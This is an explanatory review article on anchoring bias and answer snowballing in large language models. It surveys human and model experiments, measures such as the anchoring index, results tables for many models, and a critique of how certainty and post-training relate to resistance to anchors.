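# Anchoring effects and answer snowballing in large language models

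## What are anchoring and answer snowballing?

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a number or suggestion that came just before it, called the anchor. Psychologists described the effect in people in the 1970s, and researchers have since found a similar shift in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earlier text can also distort a model's answer through answer snowballing, in which the model makes a wrong claim and then supports it with further false claims. Strictly, the term covers only supporting claims that the model rejects when a user asks about them separately.

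Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six models for anchoring by asking them questions such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (he was 78). They asked the question alone, and also after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79 (the anchors). They then measured the probability each model gave to nine candidate ages between 64 and 79, and how much the slot machine sentence changed those probabilities. Across 50 questions of this kind, the models' average estimate moved toward the anchor in 82.5% of trials.

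An anchor doesn't shift every model's answer on every question. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had a median shift of zero on well-known facts, but its estimates of invented quantities were almost exactly equal to the anchor. Still, of the biases that *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested on seven models, only anchoring consistently went in the same direction as it does in humans.

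The best-known case of answer snowballing comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said no and gave its factors as 13 and 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no, so a gap in its arithmetic cannot fully explain the false factorization. The researchers called this pattern "hallucination snowballing", a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact.

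### Anchoring experiments, from people to models

In the classic anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the group that received 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that received 65 gave a median of 45. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The medians differ by 20 points and the anchors by 55. Psychologists now call the ratio of these differences, here about 0.36, the anchoring index.

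In the comparative procedure, which became the standard test, participants compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) added a systematic way to choose anchors. A separate calibration group estimated each quantity without seeing an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers became the low and high anchors for everyone else.

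Even implausible anchors can shift people's estimates. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997), students at the University of Würzburg compared Gandhi's age with either 140 or 9, then estimated it. The mean estimate was 66.7 years for those given 140 and 50.1 for those given 9.

A weakness of the comparative procedure is that it makes people consider the anchor as a possible answer, which they are rarely asked to do with a stray number in everyday life. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) therefore looked for basic anchoring, in which an uninformative number sways a judgment even though nobody asks for a comparison. In one study, students copied an identification number between 1928 and 1935 onto a questionnaire and later estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who only had to note the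 colour of the number's ink gave slightly higher estimates (a correlation of 0.16 between seeing the number and giving a higher estimate). The correlation was 0.48 for students who had to judge whether the number was larger or smaller than the number of physicians. In another study, copying 35 four-digit numbers raised the students' next estimate, but copying seven did not. Basic anchoring therefore exists in people, but it is mostly small and depends on how much attention they give the number.

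The slot machine sentence derives from these studies. It is an example of the irrelevant-number procedure, in which researchers mention an unrelated number and ask for an estimate without asking for a comparison.

Researchers have applied both procedures to language models with few changes. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Felipe Valencia-Clavijo reused the question about African countries in the United Nations. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues wrote 60 questions for the comparative procedure, which they call "semantic priming", and 40 for the irrelevant-number procedure, which they call "numerical priming".

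Huang and colleagues' comparative test takes two turns. The user first asks how many fjords there are in Norway and whether the number is higher or lower than 2500, and tells the model to reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". The user then asks the fjord question again without the anchor, and the model gives a number. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, then compared the two sets of estimates. Their irrelevant-number test takes a single turn. The user mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and asks what a pelican weighs in kilograms, and the researchers compare the answers with those given when the slot machine isn't mentioned.

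### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. All the tokens in front of it at a given moment form its context. From the context, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

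$$P(x_t = v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far, $z_v$ is the logit of the candidate token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the network then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how much probability the less likely tokens get. The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the computation starts again for the next position.

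This loop is autoregressive generation. Each new token depends on $P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$, which is conditioned on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Ordinary generation has no step that deletes a token. A model can write that its last sentence was wrong, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a limited number of cases, but the wrong sentence stays in the context.

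The prime number question shows why that matters. A model is unlikely to write a false factorization of 9677 when the context contains only the question. Once the context also contains the answer "No," the most likely continuation is a sentence explaining why the number is not prime, and that explanation needs factors.

Experimenters who can read a model's probabilities do not need it to write anything. This is how Owusu and Feldman handled Gandhi's age. A number may take up one token or several, depending on the model, so they scored each candidate age by the average log-probability of its tokens:

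$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(w_j \mid x, w_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the candidate, $w_1$ to $w_L$ are its tokens, and $w_{<j}$ are the tokens before the $j$th. Averaging keeps longer numbers from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. A softmax over the nine scores then gives a probability for each age, with and without the slot machine sentence. The method removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't show what the model would have written if it could answer freely.

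Models also differ in their training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Further training produces a post-trained model, which follows instructions, holds a conversation or reasons at length. Owusu and Feldman tested both kinds from two families of small open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They also tested "distilled" versions, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Comparing a base model with a post-trained model from the same family helps show what the further training changed.

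A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask for one with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", as Zhang and colleagues did in part of their work. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long one by default because their developers trained them to. In both cases the reasoning becomes part of the context, so the final answer depends on it. The model can then do the calculation before giving a verdict, but any early mistake in the reasoning also stays in the context and can affect the text that follows.

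Finally, an experimenter can write the start of the model's reply, which is called a prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes prefilling as a way for developers to steer the format of an answer by supplying the opening words, which Claude then continues. By April 2026 the newest Claude models no longer supported it, according to Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026), but researchers who run open models on their own machines can still use it. Prefilling is valuable for studying snowballing because researchers can put "No" after the question about 9677, whether or not the model would have written it, and see what follows.

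### Two candidate explanations

One possible explanation is that models anchor much as people do. Some psychologists think people start from the anchor and adjust too little, while others think the anchor brings to mind facts that support it. A model could have picked up a similar tendency from the human writing in its training data, or could show one because any system that estimates under uncertainty relies on whatever number is available. If so, snowballing might also be a kind of anchoring, with the model's own first answer as the anchor.

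The other candidate is autoregressive commitment, the hypothesis that a model sticks to an early claim because that claim, once written, conditions all later text. Zhang and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for the false factorization. Language models learn to produce text consistent with what precedes it, and they tend to answer a yes-or-no question before giving their reasoning. After wrongly answering "No", a model stays consistent by giving a false justification.

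They also pointed to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. When a model trains on existing text, it predicts each token from the earlier tokens in that text, which training treats as correct. In use, it predicts from tokens it generated itself, which may contain mistakes. Its training has given it little practice in continuing well from its own errors.

An anchor in the prompt acts before the model has written anything, whereas snowballing requires a claim that the model has already made. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) isolates the effect of the prompt with a multiple-choice experiment. The prompt contained a sentence about a slot machine, a question and nine lettered options, and the researchers measured the probabilities of the nine letters at the first token of the reply. In all four models tested, low anchors lowered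 the average estimate and high anchors raised it. Commitment to an earlier claim cannot explain this shift, because the model had not yet made any claim. In the 9677 case, by contrast, the user suggested no factors and no verdict, and GPT-4 gave the false factorization only after writing that the number was not prime.

People can also supply their own anchors, which blurs the boundary between anchoring and snowballing. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the partial result. If they are right, a person's own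 unfinished work can serve as an anchor, and human anchoring is more similar to a model continuing from its own first words than the wheel of fortune experiment suggests.

A language model processes the user's words and its own earlier words as tokens in one context. Chat systems mark whose turn is whose, so a model can in principle treat the two differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

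The comparative procedure mixes anchoring with answer snowballing. Once a model has answered "Higher" or "Lower", its answer stays in the context alongside the user's anchor. Suppose a model would estimate the number of Norwegian fjords at 1,000 without an anchor. If it is asked about 2,500 and replies "Lower", an estimate of 1,000 agrees with that reply, so any upward pull has to come from the anchor itself. But if it replies "Higher", only an estimate above 2,500 agrees, and commitment to the reply could produce a large shift on its own. A median over 100 runs can combine both kinds of reply. The irrelevant-number procedure avoids this problem as long as the model answers with a bare number. The problem can return with a chain of thought, because the model may mention the slot machine in its reasoning and then continue from that remark.

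## How far do numbers in the prompt move a model's estimates?

Researchers measure the shift differently for each procedure. For the comparative procedure they use the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 paper:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

The index of 0.36 in the 1974 wheel of fortune experiment means that the median estimates were a little over a third as far apart as the anchors. An index of 0 means that both groups gave the same median estimate, and an index of 1 means that the medians were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means that the group with the high anchor gave the lower median estimate. The index compares the two anchored groups with each other, not with a group that saw no anchor, so it cannot show whether the high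 anchor, the low anchor or both caused the shift.

People's scores vary from study to study. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual human range, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses 0.49 as its human benchmark. The 1974 result is slightly below Huang and colleagues' range.

In the irrelevant-number procedure there is often only one anchor, so researchers compare answers with and without it. Huang and colleagues use the relative error, averaged over $n$ pairs of answers:

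$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{v_i^{\text{anchor}} - v_i^{\text{orig}}}{v_i^{\text{orig}}} \right|$$

Here $v_i^{\text{anchor}}$ is the answer given after the irrelevant number and $v_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the answer without it. If a model's estimate of a pelican's weight rises from 10 to 12 kilograms when the prompt mentions a slot machine, the relative error for that pair is 0.2.

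### Eleven models on the SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues published their 60 comparative and 40 irrelevant-number questions as a dataset called SynAnchors. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted questions from human-written examples, and human annotators kept the ones that they could check and that models were unlikely to have memorised. One comparative question asks how much water the world's avocado farms use each year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. A few questions ask for a personal judgment, such as a fair price for a cinema ticket. One irrelevant-number question mentions 514 phone notifications and then asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (about 15).

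On the comparative questions, the researchers had the budget for only 30 answers per condition from Qwen3-235B, instead of the usual 100. They removed the largest 15% and smallest 15% of answers, and left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group. They counted a question as "anchored" only if a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p < 0.05 and the effect was large enough. The threshold was an index above 0.4 for comparative questions and a relative error above 0.2 for irrelevant numbers. They capped both measures at 1 before averaging so that a few huge values would not dominate.

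| Model | Average index | Anchored comparative questions | Average relative error | Anchored irrelevant-number questions | Anchored questions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% |
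| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The overall share falls from 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, to 22.0% for Qwen3-235B with its thinking mode on. Most of the difference comes from the irrelevant numbers, which moved the two smallest models on more than 60% of questions and Qwen3-235B on only 5%. The models differ less on the comparative questions, and even DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on almost a third of them. Some of that anchoring may come from models sticking to their "Higher" or "Lower" reply.

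The 60.5% figure is less reliable than it looks because Qwen2.5-0.5B often failed to give an answer that the researchers' software could extract. The published percentages fit 23 anchored questions out of 38 usable ones, and only two of those 38 were comparative. By the same arithmetic, Falcon3-7B has 26 usable comparative questions and Phi-3.5-mini has 29, while GPT-4o and the two reasoning models have all 60.

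Huang and colleagues conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose anchoring index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Their table supports this only weakly. Six of the eleven models reach 0.4, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only two comparative questions. Only Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B exceed 0.6, and not by much. Of the other five models, Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fall just below the human range, while GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are clearly below it. A fairer reading is that several small models from 2024 anchored about as much as people do, and the strongest models in the study anchored less. Even this comparison is loose, because the human range comes from earlier studies that asked different questions.

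### Problems with the measures

Relative error measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the slot machine stops on 114 and a model's estimate of a pelican's weight changes from 10 kilograms to 8. The relative error is 0.2, the same as for a change from 10 to 12, although only the second change is toward the anchor.

The average relative error also includes random variation between runs. Suppose a model with no anchor answers 7, 10 or 13 kilograms with equal probability. If we randomly pair these answers with other unanchored answers from the same model, the average relative error is about 0.29, which is above the 0.2 cut-off. The t-test excludes most questions where there is only noise, but a question with a tiny real shift and a lot of noise can pass both conditions. No such test is applied to the average relative errors in the table, so the gap between 0.540 for Qwen2.5-0.5B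 and 0.080 for Qwen3-235B could reflect more erratic answers from the small model as well as stronger anchoring.

The unanchored prompt also has no neutral sentence in place of the one about the slot machine, so some of the change may come from the extra sentence itself, whatever number is in it.

On a few questions, some models moved in the opposite direction to the anchors, which makes the anchoring index negative, so Huang and colleagues took its absolute value. A model that scores 0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another then averages 0.3, although overall it hasn't moved toward the anchors.

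The cut-offs are conventions too. If a model's index rose from 0.39 to 0.41 on all 60 comparative questions, the number counted as anchored could rise from zero to 60. The anchors may therefore have affected DeepSeek-R1's answers on more than the 31.7% of questions counted as anchored.

Another approach is to have the model choose from a list. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave 20 models the role of a manager who must decide, for example, what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new phone package. The model picks one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. In the anchored version, the prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. A score between −1 and 1 compares the choices made with and without the anchor. The study found evidence of all 30 biases it tested, including anchoring, in at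 least some of the models. This format makes answers easy to extract, but options ten points apart can hide small shifts, and a budget decision has no correct answer to compare the model's choice with.

Choices in design and analysis can determine what a study of anchoring finds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) calculated anchoring indices for 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions differed in model family, system prompt, question, anchor distance, how the anchor was presented and how outliers were treated. The indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, as many psychologists now do.

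### Hints from facts and from experts

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) makes the closest comparison between models and people. It uses 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things such as share prices, temperatures and flight times. Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had already used the questions to measure anchoring in people.

Lou and Sun gave each question a first hint, usually a relevant fact, then added a low or high second hint and compared the answers. For 42 questions, the second hint was also a fact. For example, a question about Tesla's share price the following Tuesday gave either the previous Tuesday's lowest price ($326.00) or its highest ($343.55). In another 12, the second hint was a prediction attributed to someone from the game. In the remaining eight, the first hint had little to do with the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4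 and GPT-4o answered every version 30 times.

The first two groups contain 54 questions, giving 162 comparisons across the three models. In all but 11, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints. Nine of the exceptions came from GPT-3.5, and Lou and Sun conclude that anchors influence stronger models more consistently. The stronger models' steadier answers may explain much of this pattern. Given only the first hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o repeated practically the same answer across all 30 runs in 78 of 108 cases, while GPT-3.5 did so on only about a quarter of the questions. When answers vary that much, chance can easily reverse a small difference between two averages.

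The predictions had a much stronger effect than the facts. On the Tesla question, GPT-4's average answers under the two hints were $4.20 apart, about 24% of the gap between the hints. Another question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on the day of a beer festival. The first hint gave 68°F for the previous Sunday, and the second was a prediction of 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". GPT-4's average answers differed by 12.69 degrees, about 79% of the gap between the two predictions, and GPT-4o's differed by 15.33 degrees, about 96%. On two other questions with predictions, both models' average answers differed by exactly as much as the predictions did.

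The eight questions with an irrelevant first hint showed no consistent pattern. One asked how many upvotes a Reddit post would get, and the first hint was the forum's number of subscribers. The second hint was either the lowest (510) or the highest (628) upvote count among the last ten posts. GPT-3.5's average answers differed by 5,684 upvotes, with the higher average following the lower hint. Dividing this difference by the 118-upvote gap between the hints gives about −48, which is almost certainly noise. If the sign were removed and the value capped at 1, the same result would count as the strongest possible anchoring.

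GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people on the same questions. However, many of the hints were useful. Last week's price helps predict next week's, so some movement toward it is reasonable, and the index does not distinguish reasonable movement from bias.

### Probabilities in six small models

*Anchors in the Machine* avoids sampling noise by reading probabilities directly. Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models from before 2025: Llama-2-7B (the largest), Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2. A typical prompt said that a spinner had stopped at 10, asked whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than 10, and then asked for a guess. Valencia-Clavijo scored all 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", converted the scores into probabilities $p_0$ to $p_{100}$, and took the expected value, $\sum_{i=0}^{100}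 i\,p_i$, as the model's estimate.

The models wrote nothing between the two questions, so the context contained no "Higher" or "Lower" reply, and any shift in their estimates had to come from the prompt alone.

Six models answered five questions, each asked with the anchors 10 and 65 and again with another pair 55 points apart, such as 20 and 75. The high anchor gave the higher estimate in 58 of the 60 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B. The size of the shift ranged from 1.5 points for Phi-2 on one question to 53.3 for Llama-2-7B on another. For the anchors 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 points, which divided by the 55-point gap gives an index of about 0.13. People in the 1974 study shifted by 20 points, an index of 0.36, but that figure comes from a single question, and the models answered different ones.

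Valencia-Clavijo also asked the original question about African countries, but left it out of these totals because the models may have seen the experiment in their training data. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 on this question raised GPT-2's estimate by 4.9 points and Llama-2-7B's from 0.1% to 63.0%, which is more than the anchor itself rose.

An expected value can be misleading when a model gives similar probabilities to many answers. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 101 answers would have an expected value of 50. GPT-Neo-125M's estimates for the five questions were all between 39 and 62, whether the anchor was low or high. Its shifts of 4 to 11 points may therefore be small changes in a nearly flat distribution, whereas a person who moves from 25% to 45% has changed a definite guess.

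### Models that gave the same price every time

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) reports a test in which five models set the launch price of a new smartwatch, with 20 runs for a low anchor and 20 for a high one. GPT-4o had an index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 had 0.06. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave a single price across all 40 runs, so the anchors did not move their estimates at all.

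A single question cannot show whether the three models disregarded the anchor or have a standard price for smartwatches that few prompts would change. Other studies also use small sets of questions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that anchoring went in the human direction in all seven models, based on five anchoring questions.

### Models released in 2026

Published tests often lag behind the models that people use. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes its twelve models as "frontier" systems, but they include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0, which all date from 2023 or earlier. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight somewhat newer models, which graded pieces of work with and without information about an earlier evaluation in the prompt. Seven gave lower scores when they had that information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, had the largest drop,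 at 0.706 points. The information included more than the earlier score, and the experiment did not isolate the score's effect.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on newer models. The study covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at low and high reasoning settings), as well as two older open models. Jhang published the study plan in October 2026, before the main data collection. The study used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. For each question, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5.

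Each pair of anchors appeared in two versions. In one, the prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower, much like the wheel of fortune in 1974. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated the index for each question with logarithms and kept its sign:

$$\text{log index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

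Logarithms measure ratios, so a question about millions of people counts the same as one about kilograms. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low anchor, so an index of 1 means the high estimate is also 2.25 times the low estimate, and an index of 0.5 means it is 1.5 times the low estimate.

The table gives the average index for each model when it answered with a single number. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

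| Model | Random number | Number from a "reliable" source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 [−0.15, 0.09] | 0.43 [0.30, 0.56] |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 [−0.07, 0.10] | 0.49 [0.38, 0.60] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 [−0.05, 0.19] | 0.22 [0.13, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 [0.01, 0.07] | 0.01 [−0.21, 0.16] |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 [−0.92, 0.97] | −0.02 [−0.85, 0.49] |
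| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 [−0.20, 2.24] | −0.37 [−1.40, 0.44] |

Random numbers barely moved the estimates of the three models from 2026, possibly because the models could already answer the questions correctly. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many of them that Jhang reported their anchoring results only as descriptions, not as formal tests. But this cannot fully explain the results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the same numbers substantially moved their estimates on the same questions when the prompt presented the numbers as reliable.

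SynAnchors reported an anchoring index of 0.340 for GPT-4o and 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1, but its prompts did not describe the anchor as random, and its index uses absolute values, which count noise as anchoring. These scores therefore don't justify concluding that newer models are no longer prone to the anchoring it measured. A fair test would give old and new models the same prompts and score them the same way.

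The results for the two open models are too uncertain to interpret. The main analysis used one answer per condition, so a few extreme estimates can change an average a lot. They affect medians less, which may be why gpt-oss-120b has a wide interval here but had a median index of exactly zero on known facts in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

There seems to be no published test of how far an irrelevant number moves the estimates of Anthropic's more powerful Fable and Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The available evidence on these models concerns a different effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses "anchoring" for the influence of the first search result. The researchers swapped the order of a page supporting a wrong answer and a page supporting the right one. For nine of the ten models, putting the wrong page first made the wrong answer more common,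 by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Too many of Fable's responses were missing to tell the direction of its effect.

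## What makes a model easier or harder to anchor?

Owusu and Feldman separated knowing the right answer from being sure of an answer, and found that only being sure predicted resistance to anchors. Certainty may therefore explain why gpt-oss-120B, in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, resisted anchors on well-known facts but not on invented quantities, even though that result looks as if knowledge protects a model.

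### Certainty and accuracy

The study's 50 questions come from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset, which collects anchors and estimates from 96 anchoring studies in people. The study tested a base, an instruction-tuned and a distilled model from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

To measure how far an anchor changed a model's probabilities, Owusu and Feldman used the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \left| P(y_i \mid x_{\text{control}}) - P(y_i \mid x_{\text{anchor}}) \right|$$

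Here $y_1$ to $y_9$ are the nine candidate answers, $x_{\text{control}}$ is the question alone and $x_{\text{anchor}}$ is the question with the slot machine sentence. The distance is the total probability that moves from some candidates to others. Suppose a model gives Gandhi's true age at death, 78, a probability of 0.50 without the anchor and 0.40 with it, and the other 0.10 goes to 79. The distance is then 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if that probability went to 64, but the expected age would fall by 1.4 years instead of rising by 0.1. In practice, the distance had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the percentage change in the expected value.

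Certainty is the probability of the model's favourite candidate before it sees any anchor:

$$C = \max_i P(y_i \mid x_{\text{control}})$$

With nine candidate ages, certainty ranges from about 0.11, when the model has no preference, to 1. A model that gives 0.90 to the wrong age is as certain as one that gives 0.90 to the right age. Accuracy is a separate measure, based on the gap between the model's expected value and the true answer.

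Owusu and Feldman then fitted a regression to all 600 observations (50 questions, two anchors, six models). When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the total variation distance was 0.037 lower on average (β = −0.037, p = .001). Accuracy had no detectable effect once certainty was included (p = .48). A second analysis, which gave each model and question its own baseline, found a slightly larger effect of certainty (β = −0.052, p < .001) and again no detectable effect of accuracy (p = .74). The main findings also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

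Confidently wrong models therefore resisted anchors about as well as confidently right ones. The one partial exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: when it was analyzed alone, larger errors were associated with larger shifts even after controlling for certainty (0.059, p < .05).

### How much of the certainty effect is arithmetic?

Some link between certainty and resistance follows from the softmax formula alone. Owusu and Feldman do not make this calculation, but it needs only one line of algebra. Suppose an anchor adds an amount $\delta$ to the score of one candidate, whose probability was $p$. Its new probability is

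$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

With two candidates, the same push of one logit ($\delta = 1$) from an anchor changes the probabilities less when the model already strongly favours one of them. If both candidates start at 0.50, the one that the anchor supports rises to 0.73, a distance of 0.23. If the model's favourite starts at 0.98 and the anchor supports the other candidate, the favourite falls only to 0.95, a distance of 0.03.

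The same pattern holds with nine candidates when the push falls on one of the eight that are not the favourite and those eight share the remaining probability equally. The distance is 0.14 when all nine start with equal probability, 0.09 when the favourite has 0.50, and about 0.004 when it has 0.98. In a regression on such data, certainty would predict resistance, even though the anchor affected every question's scores in the same way.

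The calculation also suggests why accuracy dropped out. The formula uses probabilities but not the true answer, so concentrating probability on the wrong age reduces the effect of a push as much as concentrating it on the right one.

The arithmetic takes the size of the anchor's push as given, but anchors may also push less on questions where the model is more certain. A researcher could check by measuring the change in log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. That change is exactly 1 in both cases of the two-candidate example. If it were smaller on high-certainty questions, certainty would be reducing the push itself, in addition to the arithmetic effect. Owusu and Feldman's regressions use the total variation distance, so they can't separate the two effects. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why a high anchor should push harder than a low one.

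Why an answer is stable matters less to someone who relies on it. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in logits can switch the output between two answers that each have a probability of 0.50, but if one has a probability of 0.98, the change must be about 3.9 logits. Low certainty is therefore a useful warning sign, but measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities and a run of the question without the anchor, which already supplies an unanchored answer. Certainty is more useful for finding questions where another, unnoticed number could change the answer.

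### Training and the direction of the anchor

Owusu and Feldman conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance to anchoring. When they pooled the two base models, the slope for certainty was only −0.012 and could easily have been chance (p = .54). The slope was steeper by 0.072 in the instruction-tuned models (p = .008) and by 0.054 in the distilled ones (p = .021).

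The results for individual models give this conclusion less support. In the table, a more negative certainty coefficient means certainty predicted more resistance. The next column shows how much larger the total variation distance was after a high anchor than after a low one, and the last two show how often the model's expected value moved toward the anchor.

| Model | Certainty coefficient | Extra shift from high anchor | Moved toward low anchor | Moved toward high anchor |
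|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.055 | 0.056 | 92% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | 0.035 (n.s.) | 64% | 78% |
| Llama-8B, distilled | −0.066 | 0.023 (n.s.) | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.023 (n.s.) | 0.046 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.084 | 0.128 | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen-7B, distilled | −0.017 | 0.025 | 74% | 90% |

("n.s." means not significant at the 0.05 level.)

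In the Llama family, instruction tuning left the coefficient practically unchanged, and distillation made it only slightly steeper. In the Qwen family, instruction tuning made it much steeper, but the distilled model has the weakest link of all six. So only one of the four post-trained models clearly differs from its base model in the expected direction. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the pooled figure for base models was so small because the two models' certainty scales differ, and combining their results can hide a real link within each. The coefficients are also hard to compare because the standard deviation of certainty is calculated separately for each model, so one standard deviation can be a large change in one model and a small change in another.

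The comparison with the distilled Qwen model is also doubtful, because its developers started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics rather than the general base model in the table. Owusu and Feldman suggest that mathematical training might explain the weak link, but they cannot test this with these six models.

High anchors shifted the probabilities more than low anchors in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. The gap was widest at medium certainty. Instruction tuning seems to affect responses to high and low anchors differently. Both base models moved toward the low anchor on 92% of questions, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on exactly half, the rate expected by chance. Low anchors still changed that model's probabilities, but not consistently downward.

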